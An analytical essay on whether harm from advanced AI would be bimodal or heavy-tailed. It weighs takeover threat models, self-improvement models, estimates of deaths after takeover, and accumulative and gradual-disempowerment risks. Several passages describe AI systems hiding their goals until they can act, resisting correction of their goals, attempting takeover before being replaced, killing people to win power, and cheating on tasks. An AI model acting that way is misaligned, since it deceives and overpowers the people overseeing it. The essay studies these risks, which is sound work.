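For failures that spread from one AI system to another, the most important unknown is R, the average number of further failures that each one causes. We would also need to know how much R varies between kinds of failure, and how quickly people could lower it once a failure began to spread. A flaw that takes weeks to spread leaves time for the kind of response that filled the gap in the Piedmont simulation, but one that spreads in minutes may not.

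The shape also depends on how many connections there are between systems and on how similar the systems are, though similarity has opposite effects in two of the models. In Watts's networks, global cascades become less likely when all the nodes have the same threshold, because there are fewer easily switched nodes to carry a cascade. In the pattern proposed for the rats' neurons, similarity makes system-wide events more likely. Knowing that thousands of companies use the same AI model is therefore not enough to determine the shape without also knowing whether one system's failure pushes others towards failing or a common trigger sets them all off together.

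The shape that a threshold in AI capability produces depends on how much harm follows immediately after systems cross it. Arguments that self-improving AI would escape human control are based on the assumption that harm would jump to near the cap, which belongs in the table's bottom row. If harm instead began near zero and grew with capability, the tail would depend on how far capability advanced before anyone stopped it.

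Researchers cannot answer these questions from a record of small incidents alone, because a dense network and a stable one produce much the same record until the dense one fails. The rat experiment suggests a way to get better evidence. Researchers could plant failures in test networks of AI agents, vary how strongly the agents depend on each other, and see whether the distribution of failure sizes changes shape.

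## Why might harm be either small or near-total?

People who expect harm from advanced AI to be either small or near-total usually believe there is a threshold past which people can no longer contain an AI system's mistakes and the system can determine what happens to the world. A threshold produces a gap between small and near-total harm only if harm jumps there, so they also need to explain why it would jump.

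### Decisive strategic advantage

The best-known reason comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely.
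2. Intelligence doesn't determine goals, so a superintelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Almost any final goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and to stop people from interfering.
4. So existential catastrophe is a plausible default result of building a superintelligence.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) reconstructs the book's central argument with a very strong premise about power, that an early superintelligence would have the means to take control of any resource on Earth, including people.

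On this argument, the goals of a single dominant AI system would determine how much harm occurs. Harm would be small if those goals were good, because the system could protect a good future, and near-total if they were bad, because nobody could force it to compromise.

The same lead in time gives a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. If capability doubles every T months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader is 2^(L/T) times as capable as its nearest rival. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. A rival could probably still resist a leader 1.4 times as capable.

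Progress so far looks more like the slower case. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) describes it as continuous and "medium-fast". She gives this as one reason people concerned with the very long run now worry more about small groups of humans seizing power. At that speed, some people have time to notice how useful a superintelligence would be and to plan to control it.

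Several superintelligences of similar strength wouldn't necessarily protect people either. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that they could negotiate with each other, divide the gains and leave humanity out. Humanity could then lose control even if no single system had a decisive advantage.

The harder problem for a bimodal conclusion is an AI that is strong enough to do enormous damage but too weak to win. Such a system could kill hundreds of millions of people in an attack that also led to its own destruction. Bostrom's argument explains why outcomes would cluster near total harm, but the middle of the distribution is empty only if AI systems pass quickly through this range of capability.

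### Does self-improvement fizzle or run away?

The passage could be quick if AI systems improve AI. The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965, and *Uncontrollable AI as an Existential Risk* quotes him. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

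The conclusion doesn't follow if improvements become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. A simple model shows where the balance lies. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips, and the amount of research they do each month is proportional to the quality of the software. Let r be the number of times the software doubles in quality whenever the total research done so far doubles. Then

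$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for this doubling}} = 2^{(1-r)/r}$$

If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take the following times.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 512 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 years |
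| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

The threshold is r = 1, much like R = 1 for epidemics. Progress slows if r is below 1, because each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, the doublings speed up and the equations reach infinite quality in a finite time, about 4.6 years when r is 1.2, though real software would hit some physical limit first.

Whether the threshold produces two clusters depends on what someone believes about r. Someone who thinks r is either about 0.5 or about 2 should expect progress to stall or explode. But if they think r is between 0.8 and 1.2, they should expect a thousandfold improvement to take anywhere from 3 to 12 years. The model's assumptions also favor runaway progress. It holds r constant, although r would fall if the easy improvements ran out, and it ignores the chips that researchers need for experiments.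 A loop that started above the threshold could therefore stop at an intermediate level.

Even if AI systems became very capable very quickly, harm would jump only if they also had the wrong goals and people failed to correct them in time.

### No second try

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that people will get no chance to correct a superintelligence. They divide the development of AI into two periods. In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. In the second, a superintelligence "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed".

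Researchers can safely test their methods only on systems from Before, which, if they reason correctly, see no realistic chance of taking over. The methods must then work on systems from After, which do see such a chance, and nobody can test them under that condition beforehand. Engineers sometimes succeed at this on the first attempt when they have a strong theory of what they are building, but nobody has such a theory of AI. If the methods fail, everyone dies, so nobody can improve them and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers should not build a superintelligence with anything like today's understanding.

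Their online supplement compares this to choosing a dictator. Suppose you make your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of a town to test whether he could be trusted to rule the country. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and could throw him out, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

A built-in way to make corrections later doesn't remove the difficulty, because the first error can destroy that mechanism. Yudkowsky's example in *Irretrievability* is the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In November 1982, engineers sent it a battery software update that accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, and the engineers never regained contact. Developers would likewise be unable to correct a superintelligence that resisted changes to its goals.

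But an irreversible failure may still be unlikely. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) points out that sipping from a bottle of water is a "critical try" at finding out whether it contains deadly poison. Nobody worries, because the water is almost certainly fine. For AI, the probability of failure depends on how well lessons from weaker systems carry over. A reply to *Irretrievability* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error before the critical point.

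Yudkowsky accepts that earlier systems can teach something, but he argues that the jump from an AI that cannot take over to one that can is far larger than changes in conditions that have defeated much better-understood projects. NASA knew the relevant physics almost exactly, yet in 1993 it lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel and oxidiser vapour that leaked and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, which no test on Earth had reproduced. The comparison is a reason for caution, but we cannot estimate a probability from it, because a space probe is not trained and corrected through many generations of increasingly capable predecessors.

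The computer scientist Boaz Barak objects in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single threshold after which it is too late to prevent catastrophe. In the discussion below the piece, he predicts that failures will grow in magnitude as companies give AI systems longer tasks and more responsibility. If people still end in catastrophe, he thinks, they will have "had many shots and missed them all". He finds a catastrophe without warning very unlikely, because one generation of models would have to develop hidden goals, care only about taking over the world, identify with later models, and wait several generations for them to act.

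One answer in that discussion is that a capable system with such goals wouldn't reveal them early, because that would obviously be a bad strategy. Good behaviour would then look the same whether the system was safe or waiting, much as Watts's dense network looks stable until it fails. But another comment suggests that a system with only a 10% chance of a successful takeover might try anyway if it expected stronger systems to replace it soon. Most such attempts would fail, but some could still kill many people.

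The disagreement is therefore mainly about the middle of the distribution. Barak accepts that AI systems built into all our infrastructure could do damage "up to an extinction level event" if they all turned malicious together. Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence could make a mistake that isn't severe. The single-try argument implies that people won't learn from the worst failures After, not that every failure After is total. Barak's growing failures would cover much of the range between small harm and those worst failures, while Yudkowsky and Soares's patient AI would cause no harm in that range.

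Experience does not yet show whether the distribution of harm is bimodal or heavy-tailed. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the AI systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Researchers have therefore so far observed only systems without that ability.

### The fragility of value

Losing control to AI systems might not mean losing everything of value if the systems' goals were close enough to human values. The thesis that value is fragile, which Yudkowsky named, implies that a near match is not enough. In his example, a system that had no equivalent of boredom, and so valued every part of a good life except variety, might fill the universe with a single excellent experience, repeated forever.

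The argument for near-total harm has three premises. A good future requires many different things, and losing any one of them ruins it. A powerful AI's goals will omit at least one of these things. The AI will then sacrifice whatever its goals omit, because the resources needed for it could always serve something the goals include. It follows that slightly wrong goals would lead to the loss of almost everything of value.

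The first premise concerns how the parts of value combine. Suppose there are ten parts, each scored from 0 to 1. A future with one part at 0 and the other nine at 1 is worth nothing if overall value is the product of the scores, but 0.9 if it is the average. Even when the scores are multiplied, some errors leave part of the value intact. For example, a future in which all ten parts score 0.9 is worth about 0.35. Near-total loss requires errors that remove a part completely, so the third premise matters as much as the first.

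*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) relies on the fragility of value and the orthogonality thesis to explain why AI systems wouldn't be friendly by default. Evidence from language models counts somewhat against the orthogonality thesis. Hutchinson notes that these models can work out what people want from a short, vague request. When their goals do differ from ours, the difference is often easy to understand, as when a model cheats to complete a task. Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence would certainly understand human values, and the danger is that it would *prefer* something else. The distinction is fair, but a system that learns human concepts in order to predict human text has at least some chance of also picking up human preferences. The argument for near-total loss requires either that this chance is small or that the system would copy those preferences badly.

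Fragility concerns the value of the whole future and leaves open what happens to the people alive at the time. A superintelligence could keep them alive using very little of its resources.

### How many people would a takeover kill?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems take over, there is a 25% chance of human extinction, and he expects about 50% of living people to die. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. He also counts as deaths cases where an AI rewires people's brains so drastically, without their informed consent, that they become very different people.

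Greenblatt gives three ways that attempts at AI takeover could kill people. AI systems might kill people to take or keep power, and failed attempts could also kill many. After taking power, the systems might expand industry so fast that they boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials. They might also want to kill people, or do something equally bad to them, because training gave them strange preferences about humans.

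Industrial expansion would kill everyone if the systems had no reason to prevent it, but Greenblatt argues that a very weak reason would be enough for them to keep people alive. Moving people into shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Such a delay would reduce the resources that the systems could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning computer emulations of their brains, might use a trillionth of those resources. Commenting on Hutchinson's essay, the philosopher William MacAskill similarly points out that all of current civilisation uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources.

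The weak reason could be that the systems care slightly about people, or that they could trade with someone else who does, such as aliens they meet later. Greenblatt includes acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each predict what the other would do and act as though they had made a bargain. He puts the chance of at least a weak reason at 85%.

He then allows a 20% chance that a weak reason isn't enough. The systems might be so impatient that even a month's delay matters to them. Several of them might be in an industrial race where any that slowed down would fall behind. Or they might never get round to such a minor task, as often happens in human organisations. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%. Two small adjustments, for systems that care much more about people and for systems that don't want rapid expansion, bring the chance that most people survive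 the expansion to about 75%.

| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| A wish to kill or harm people | 8% | 4% | No estimate |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | No estimate | 5% | 25% |

If the causes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to extinction is 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), or about 22%. Greenblatt rounds this to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share is

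$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

The 35% figure is an average, and many different distributions could produce it. Every takeover that stops short of extinction might kill about a third of humanity, or a third of those takeovers might kill nearly everyone while the rest kill almost nobody. Greenblatt's details suggest a mix of the two. He gives a 10% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people but not all of them, and he thinks the takeover itself could kill most people or hardly any.

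### Objections to Greenblatt's estimate

The estimate depends heavily on what it means for an AI to care slightly. In the comments on Greenblatt's notes, one reader objects that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly preferred people to survive might still prefer the galaxy.

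Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of caring, in which a system gives up a tiny fraction of its resources, however many it has. Many people care this way. Even people with fairly utilitarian views, he says, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. His critics doubt that an advanced AI would share this trait, and one thinks the trait would damage the system's general capabilities. Nobody has evidence about the preferences of such a system, so it is hard to defend the 85% as more than a guess. The argument does establish that survival after a takeover requires much less than successful alignment.

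Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic. In the comments, he gives a 35% chance that AI systems would care enough by themselves to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He gives a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, if the systems care about such trades and nobody offers more for a different outcome. He also puts the chance that industrial expansion causes something like extinction at about 25%, up from 15%. Using that figure in the calculation above, with the others unchanged, raises the total chance of extinction from 22% to 32%.

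An AI's weak concern for people wouldn't protect them during the takeover itself, when killing them might help the AI win. Soares thinks that dismantling humanity would be easier than monitoring it well enough to stop people from building a rival superintelligence. Greenblatt counters that human coups usually kill a small fraction of the population, because bloodshed provokes resistance. Several readers object that coup leaders want subjects and trading partners, and an AI might want neither.

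This dispute also affects the shape of the distribution. Greenblatt asks whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's chances of taking over much more than killing 30%. If it wouldn't, the AI might stop at 30%. One reader suggests that an AI could start a nuclear war, and Greenblatt guesses that a large one would kill less than 25% of humanity. A takeover that succeeded in either of these ways could cause harm in the middle of the distribution.

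### Levin's case for two clusters

In a 2026 reply, Levin argues that the distribution of deaths is much more sharply bimodal than Greenblatt suggests. He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence drives humanity extinct or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do.

Levin's figures cover every outcome, including those in which no AI tries to take over, so they can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's, which apply only if a takeover happens.

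| | Greenblatt | Levin |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes covered | Takeovers only | All outcomes |
| Extinction | 25% | 29%, including a captive remnant |
| Deaths between 1% and 99% | No estimate | 8% |
| Deaths below 1% | No estimate | 63% |
| Expected deaths if a takeover happens | About 50% | About 89% |

Suppose every takeover kills more than 1% of people, and takeovers account for all 37% of outcomes with that many deaths. If the intermediate outcomes kill half of humanity on average, expected deaths in a takeover are (29 + 4)/37, or 89% of humanity, which matches Levin's figure. If takeovers that kill hardly anyone made up another 20 points of probability, taken from the other 63%, the figure would fall to 33/57, or 58%, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate. Much of the apparent disagreement about expected deaths could therefore come from different assumptions about whether a takeover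 can happen with almost no deaths.

His first argument is that people would resist. For industry to kill billions of people as a side effect, an AI would have to disempower humanity almost instantly. It would also have to care enough about people to choose a non-lethal takeover, but too little to prevent billions of deaths afterwards. More likely, people would see the oceans heating up and fight desperately. They would either win early, or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat.

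This is a good objection to the idea that a stable world could follow the accidental death of half of humanity. But it covers only how the conflict ends. A war that people eventually won could still kill hundreds of millions of people, which would put it in the middle band. And if people had gradually handed over armies and factories, they might have lost the means to resist before the oceans began to warm.

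Levin next compares humanity's defences to a body that compensates for an injury until it suddenly can't. During a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories keep deaths down, but if they fail, deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but massacres can follow if it is defeated. He expects defences against a hostile superintelligence either to hold or to collapse completely.

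But harm can rise suddenly without reaching near-total loss. An increase in deaths from 1% of humanity to 10% is tenfold, yet still well inside Levin's middle band. Pandemics and genocides have usually left many survivors even after the defences failed. To get from collapse to extinction, Levin needs either an attacker that keeps going until nobody is left or a process, such as self-replicating robots, that doesn't stop by itself.

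Levin's third argument is that only a narrow range of conditions would kill about half of humanity, and he uses air accidents as an analogy. Most airliner accidents kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, he says, roughly half kill everyone aboard, and only a small minority kill an intermediate share, such as 35% or 50%. Few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that about half of the passengers survive.

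Recent crashes fit this pattern fairly well. Of six airliner crashes from 2024 and 2025 that each killed more than 30 people, three killed everyone aboard: Voepass 2283 in Brazil, American Eagle 5342 in Washington and Angara 2311 in Russia. Jeju Air 2216 killed 179 of 181, and Air India 171 killed 241 of 242. Only Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, which killed 38 of 67, was near the middle. This is a small sample, and requiring more than 30 deaths excludes crashes such as Asiana 214 in 2013, which killed 3 of 307. Some older accidents were also clearly intermediate. A fire on a British Airtours jet at Manchester killed 55 of the 137 people aboard in 1985, and 112 of 296 died when United 232 crash-landed at Sioux City in 1989.

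The analogy is weaker than the accident data. Passengers in a crash share one cabin and one impact, so they tend to live or die together. Humanity is spread over every continent, and very large disasters have often killed an intermediate share of the people exposed to them. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, and the Second World War killed about 3% of humanity. The analogy is fair for harms that would reach everyone, such as boiling oceans or deliberate extermination, but poor for a war or for a pathogen that some populations avoid.

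Levin adds that a superintelligence could have far more destructive power than it needed, as the nuclear powers did within a few decades of Hiroshima. But those countries built tens of thousands of warheads and have used two in war. Excess destructive power makes it easier for an AI to cause extinction if that is its goal, but does not give it that goal.

Levin's last argument is that a superintelligence might act irrationally. Greenblatt's shelters would need few resources, but that helps only if the superintelligence weighs trade-offs sensibly. According to Levin, when current models defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. A future system might do something similar on a larger scale and decide to kill everyone, even at great loss and risk to itself.

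Greenblatt had already listed irrationality as a reason weak caring might fail, so the question is how much weight to give it. Irrationality probably raises the chance of extinction. But it doesn't clearly make intermediate levels of harm unlikely, since an erratic system is also more likely to attack too early, change its plans or fail to finish an attack.

Others share Levin's conclusion. In the comments on Hutchinson's essay, Linch finds a death rate near 35% implausible even for a very violent takeover, and considers rates under 5% and over 95% both more plausible. Levin's case for this split in death rates is strongest when a takeover succeeds and the system faces no serious opposition, and weaker for failed attempts and long wars.

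Levin's low cluster is also wide. One percent of humanity is 80 million people, roughly the number who died in the Second World War, so the 63% covers everything from no deaths to one of the worst disasters in history. The distribution within that range could have a heavy tail. His figures form two clusters when harm is measured as the share of humanity killed, but they don't show how the probability of a 1,000-death disaster compares with that of a 10-million-death one.

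### Losing control without losing everyone

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes a statement in which Christiano writes that if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of ...". He adds that if this happens, "most people could die", which makes mass death a possible consequence of losing control, not a certain one.

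Loss of control and deaths can have quite different distributions. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a takeover is 30%, and that otherwise people keep control and few die. Suppose also that a takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction, which is Greenblatt's estimate. In takeovers without extinction, the share of people killed is assumed to be spread evenly between 0% and 70%, which gives his average of 35%.

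| Share lost | Human control over the future | Human lives |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 70% | 73% |
| 10% to 90% | 0% | 19% |
| Over 90% | 30% | 7.5% |

Both columns describe the same events. In the control column, the events form two clusters with nothing between them. In the deaths column, they form a large cluster at the bottom, a substantial middle and a smaller group at the top.

Several writers think AI takeover is much more likely than human extinction. MacAskill thinks that if humanity loses power, its chance of surviving past 2100 is more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or higher. Freitas Groff's *AI Reference Classes* (2023) estimates starting probabilities from past events comparable to an AI takeover or an extinction caused by AI. In this exercise, which he calls rough and non-academic, the expected degree of AI control over the world was far higher than the probability of human extinction.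 *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's Asterisk review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but disagree more about whether people would die out.

The control column splits cleanly partly because the definition of a takeover includes the words *effectively all*, so every takeover counts as a near-total loss of control. AI systems that bargained for a third of the world's resources, or held a few countries while people held the rest, would fall in the row that the example leaves at 0%. Bostrom's argument gives a reason to expect that row to stay near 0%, since a system with a decisive advantage doesn't need to share. Systems without such an advantage might have to settle for part of the world.

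## Why might AI cause harms of every size?

Most of the ways AI could do harm don't require a takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) arranges them on a scale of severity. Failures that affect particular people or places, such as a car crash or a regional power cut, are at the bottom. Catastrophes that affect roughly 10% of the world's population but allow recovery are further up, and existential risks are at the top.

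The case for a heavy tail needs mechanisms that make intermediate harms fairly likely. A list of possible harms of every size isn't enough, because a bimodal distribution could include the same harms and give the middle ones almost no probability.

### Misuse and the record of epidemics and wars

People who use AI to kill would probably do it by existing means, such as pathogens and weapons. If so, the harm should have the same severity distribution as past harm from those means, which researchers have estimated from historical data.

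Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. Above about 200,000 deaths, they estimate a power-law tail with an α of 0.62 (0.47 to 0.91 within one standard error). An epidemic can't kill more than the world's population, so they rescaled the death tolls to remove this limit, fitted the tail, and converted the result back. The fitted average for epidemics in the tail is 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the data, because the fit allows for epidemics larger than any on record.

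Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same data and doubts that they establish a power law. His own power-law fit starts at about 33,000 deaths and has an α of 0.34. A lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law, fits equally well and covers all 72 epidemics. The record is also patchy, with only the Black Death listed between 735 and 1485.

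The fits are hard to tell apart within the range of the data but diverge beyond it. The next table extends each fit to today's population, ignoring the cap. The percentages are chances for a single epidemic, given that it kills more than 1,000 people.

| Fit | At least 800 million deaths | 8 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb, α = 0.62 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Corral, power law, α = 0.34 | 1.9% | 0.8% |
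| Corral, lognormal | 0.3% | 0.04% |

None of the three distributions has a gap below the cap, but the probability of extinction is more than 20 times as high under Corral's power law as under his lognormal.

Wars have a similar tail. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyses 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The sizes of the 51 largest, each with at least 7,061 battle deaths, fit a power law with an α of 0.53. (Clauset reports the exponent for probability density, which is one higher, at 1.53.) According to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), the median interstate war killed 7,900 people in battle and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance of at least one war that large in any 100 years. He also finds that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last until about 2100 to be strong evidence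 that the risk had fallen.

The distribution of casualties has a thinner tail for single attacks than for whole wars. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) finds an exponent α of about 1.5 for attacks and between 0.5 and 0.7 for wars. Its simulations reproduce the heavier tail for wars by adding up the attacks in each war and letting the exponent vary from one war to the next. Variation in R, the number of further failures that each failure causes, also makes the tail heavier for chain reactions.

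### More attacks, or worse ones?

AI could make attacks more frequent. Grey and Segerie point out that one motivated person using AI might do what used to take a team of experts. If twice as many people attempt attacks and nothing else changes, harms of every size become twice as likely and α stays the same.

AI could also change α. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, observes that the growth rate of an epidemic can be thin-tailed while its death toll follows a power law. To see how, suppose deaths grow exponentially at a rate r for a time t, until people contain the disease. Suppose also that r follows an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, with mean m. Then

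$$P(\text{deaths} \ge x) \propto x^{-1/(mt)}$$

so α is 1/(mt). Doubling the average growth rate halves α, and so does doubling the time before containment. AI could therefore make the tail heavier by helping an attacker design a faster-spreading pathogen, or thinner by helping health authorities detect outbreaks sooner.

A change in α matters most for the largest disasters. Suppose epidemics above 200,000 deaths follow a Pareto distribution with an α of 0.62, and AI halves α to 0.31 without making these epidemics more common. The chance that one of them reaches 2 million deaths doubles, but the chance that it reaches 800 million rises 13-fold.

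The historical exponents may not carry over to deliberate attacks. Unlike a natural epidemic, an attack can be designed to kill as many people as possible, for example by releasing several pathogens at once or choosing one that spreads widely before anyone falls ill. A capable group that wanted extinction could produce a cluster of harms near the cap, unrelated to the historical tail (a dragon king in Sornette's sense). But most attackers want something less than extinction, and many of those who do want it would fail partway. Misuse is therefore still a good reason to expect harms between thousands and hundreds of millions of deaths.

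### Accidents grow with deployment

The size of an accident depends on how widely people use an AI system and how much it controls without anyone checking. A fault in a system that advises one hospital harms a few patients, but the same kind of fault in a system that runs a power grid could black out a region. Organisations adopt AI with every combination of reach and autonomy, so accidents should also come in many sizes.

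These harms should also be heavy-tailed, because the factors multiply. Suppose the damage equals the number of sites with the fault, times the hours before anyone notices, times the damage per site per hour. The logarithm of the damage is then a sum, so with enough independent factors, the damage is roughly lognormal.

Accidents can also spread. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the examples of a small trading error that sets off a chain of automated responses in financial markets, and a failed power station that brings down others on the grid. AI errors can also grow when one system builds on another's flawed output. Kasirzadeh also describes military AI as closely tied to economics and politics, so a failure there could affect relations between states.

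Most of these accidents could cause only limited harm, far short of extinction. Engineers can restart a grid, and an exchange can suspend trading. An accident would have to set off another disaster to kill a large share of humanity, and the clearest example is a military accident that leads to nuclear war. Accidents produce harms throughout the lower part of the distribution, but they might produce very few just short of extinction. Heavy reliance on the same few systems could also create a gap among smaller harms, if faults usually stayed small but occasionally hit every user at once.

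### Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, is mainly concerned with the cumulative effect of smaller harms. She contrasts two kinds of existential risk. In the decisive kind, a very powerful AI abruptly causes extinction or permanent ruin. In the accumulative kind, a series of lesser disruptions weakens society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

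In her example, manipulation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and job losses have damaged economies and people's trust in each other by 2040. None of these harms is existential by itself. An AI-driven cyberattack then disables power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out, while disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Governments can no longer coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

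The feedback formula from climate science offers a simple model of this erosion. Suppose each disruption causes further disruption equal to a fraction g of its own size, so an initial shock of size s causes a total loss of s/(1 − g). As society becomes more fragile, g rises. A shock that would reduce world output by 1% without feedback reduces it by 2% when g is 0.5, 10% when g is 0.9 and 50% when g is 0.98. If g reaches 1, the losses keep growing until something outside the formula stops them.

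Before reaching the threshold, a society could suffer a loss of almost any size, depending on how fragile it was when the shock came. But the catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes happens beyond the threshold. Societies recover unless they cross it, after which they never do, so the distribution has a second peak that takes longer to appear. Mid-sized losses become common only if shocks often strike when g is high but still below 1. Frequent shocks would make that more likely, and the damage might also persuade governments to repair what had eroded.

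The weakest part of the account is the claim that nobody could reverse the collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread to every country, but not why the survivors couldn't rebuild. If they usually could, an accumulated catastrophe would fall in the middle of the distribution of deaths and near the bottom of the distribution of lost future value. Kasirzadeh leaves simulations of the process to future work.

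### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control permanently without a collapse. Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. In the United States, for example, pay for labour is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. If AI replaces human workers, officials and soldiers, that dependence weakens. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, like governments funded by oil revenue today.

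Competition drives the process, even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys anyone. Companies and states that keep people in charge lose ground to those that hand decisions to AI. The losses also reinforce each other, because companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain land, energy and other necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar pathway, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses and then to people being unable to afford to survive. Relative disempowerment might kill nobody, but Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss of human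 potential, so it ranks high when harm is measured by lost future value.

Because people's share of influence can take any value from 0% to 100%, this process looks like a natural source of partial losses. Whether it ends in one depends on the feedback. As an invented example, let h be people's share of influence, and suppose it changes each year at the rate

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = 0.2\,h(1-h)(h-0.6)$$

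Above 60%, people's influence helps them gain more, and below 60% they keep losing it. A society that starts at 65% has 72% after 20 years and eventually approaches 100%. One that starts at 55% has 46% after 20 years, takes about 54 years to fall to 10%, and eventually approaches zero. Both outcomes look moderate at 20 years, even though the societies are heading to opposite extremes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of self-reinforcing feedback and call the resulting loss "effectively irreversible", so their argument implies a gradual path to a second peak.

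In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes things worse. People have often resisted disruptive technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have more recently used strikes and collective bargaining to demand protection from AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths because their institutions differ.

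In the example, if resistance grew as people lost influence, the last factor could change sign to 0.6 − h. Influence would then settle at 60% from any starting point between 0% and 100%, so a partial loss could last indefinitely.

Resistance might be too weak to do this. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run security forces to make protest and revolution much harder. Competition between countries would also favour those that gave AI the most control. Jedlička himself thinks conflict could produce sudden breaks as well as reversals. His objection shows that a lasting intermediate outcome is possible, but gives no reason to think it is likely.

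### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor call these technologies normal even though they transformed society, and reject the common view of AI as something like a separate species. In *at a glance*, a list of their essays, they summarise a later one as claiming that no capability threshold "will lead to sudden impacts".

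Their latest statement is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published in November. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also call resilience the most neglected defence today and want it to become central to managing AI risks.

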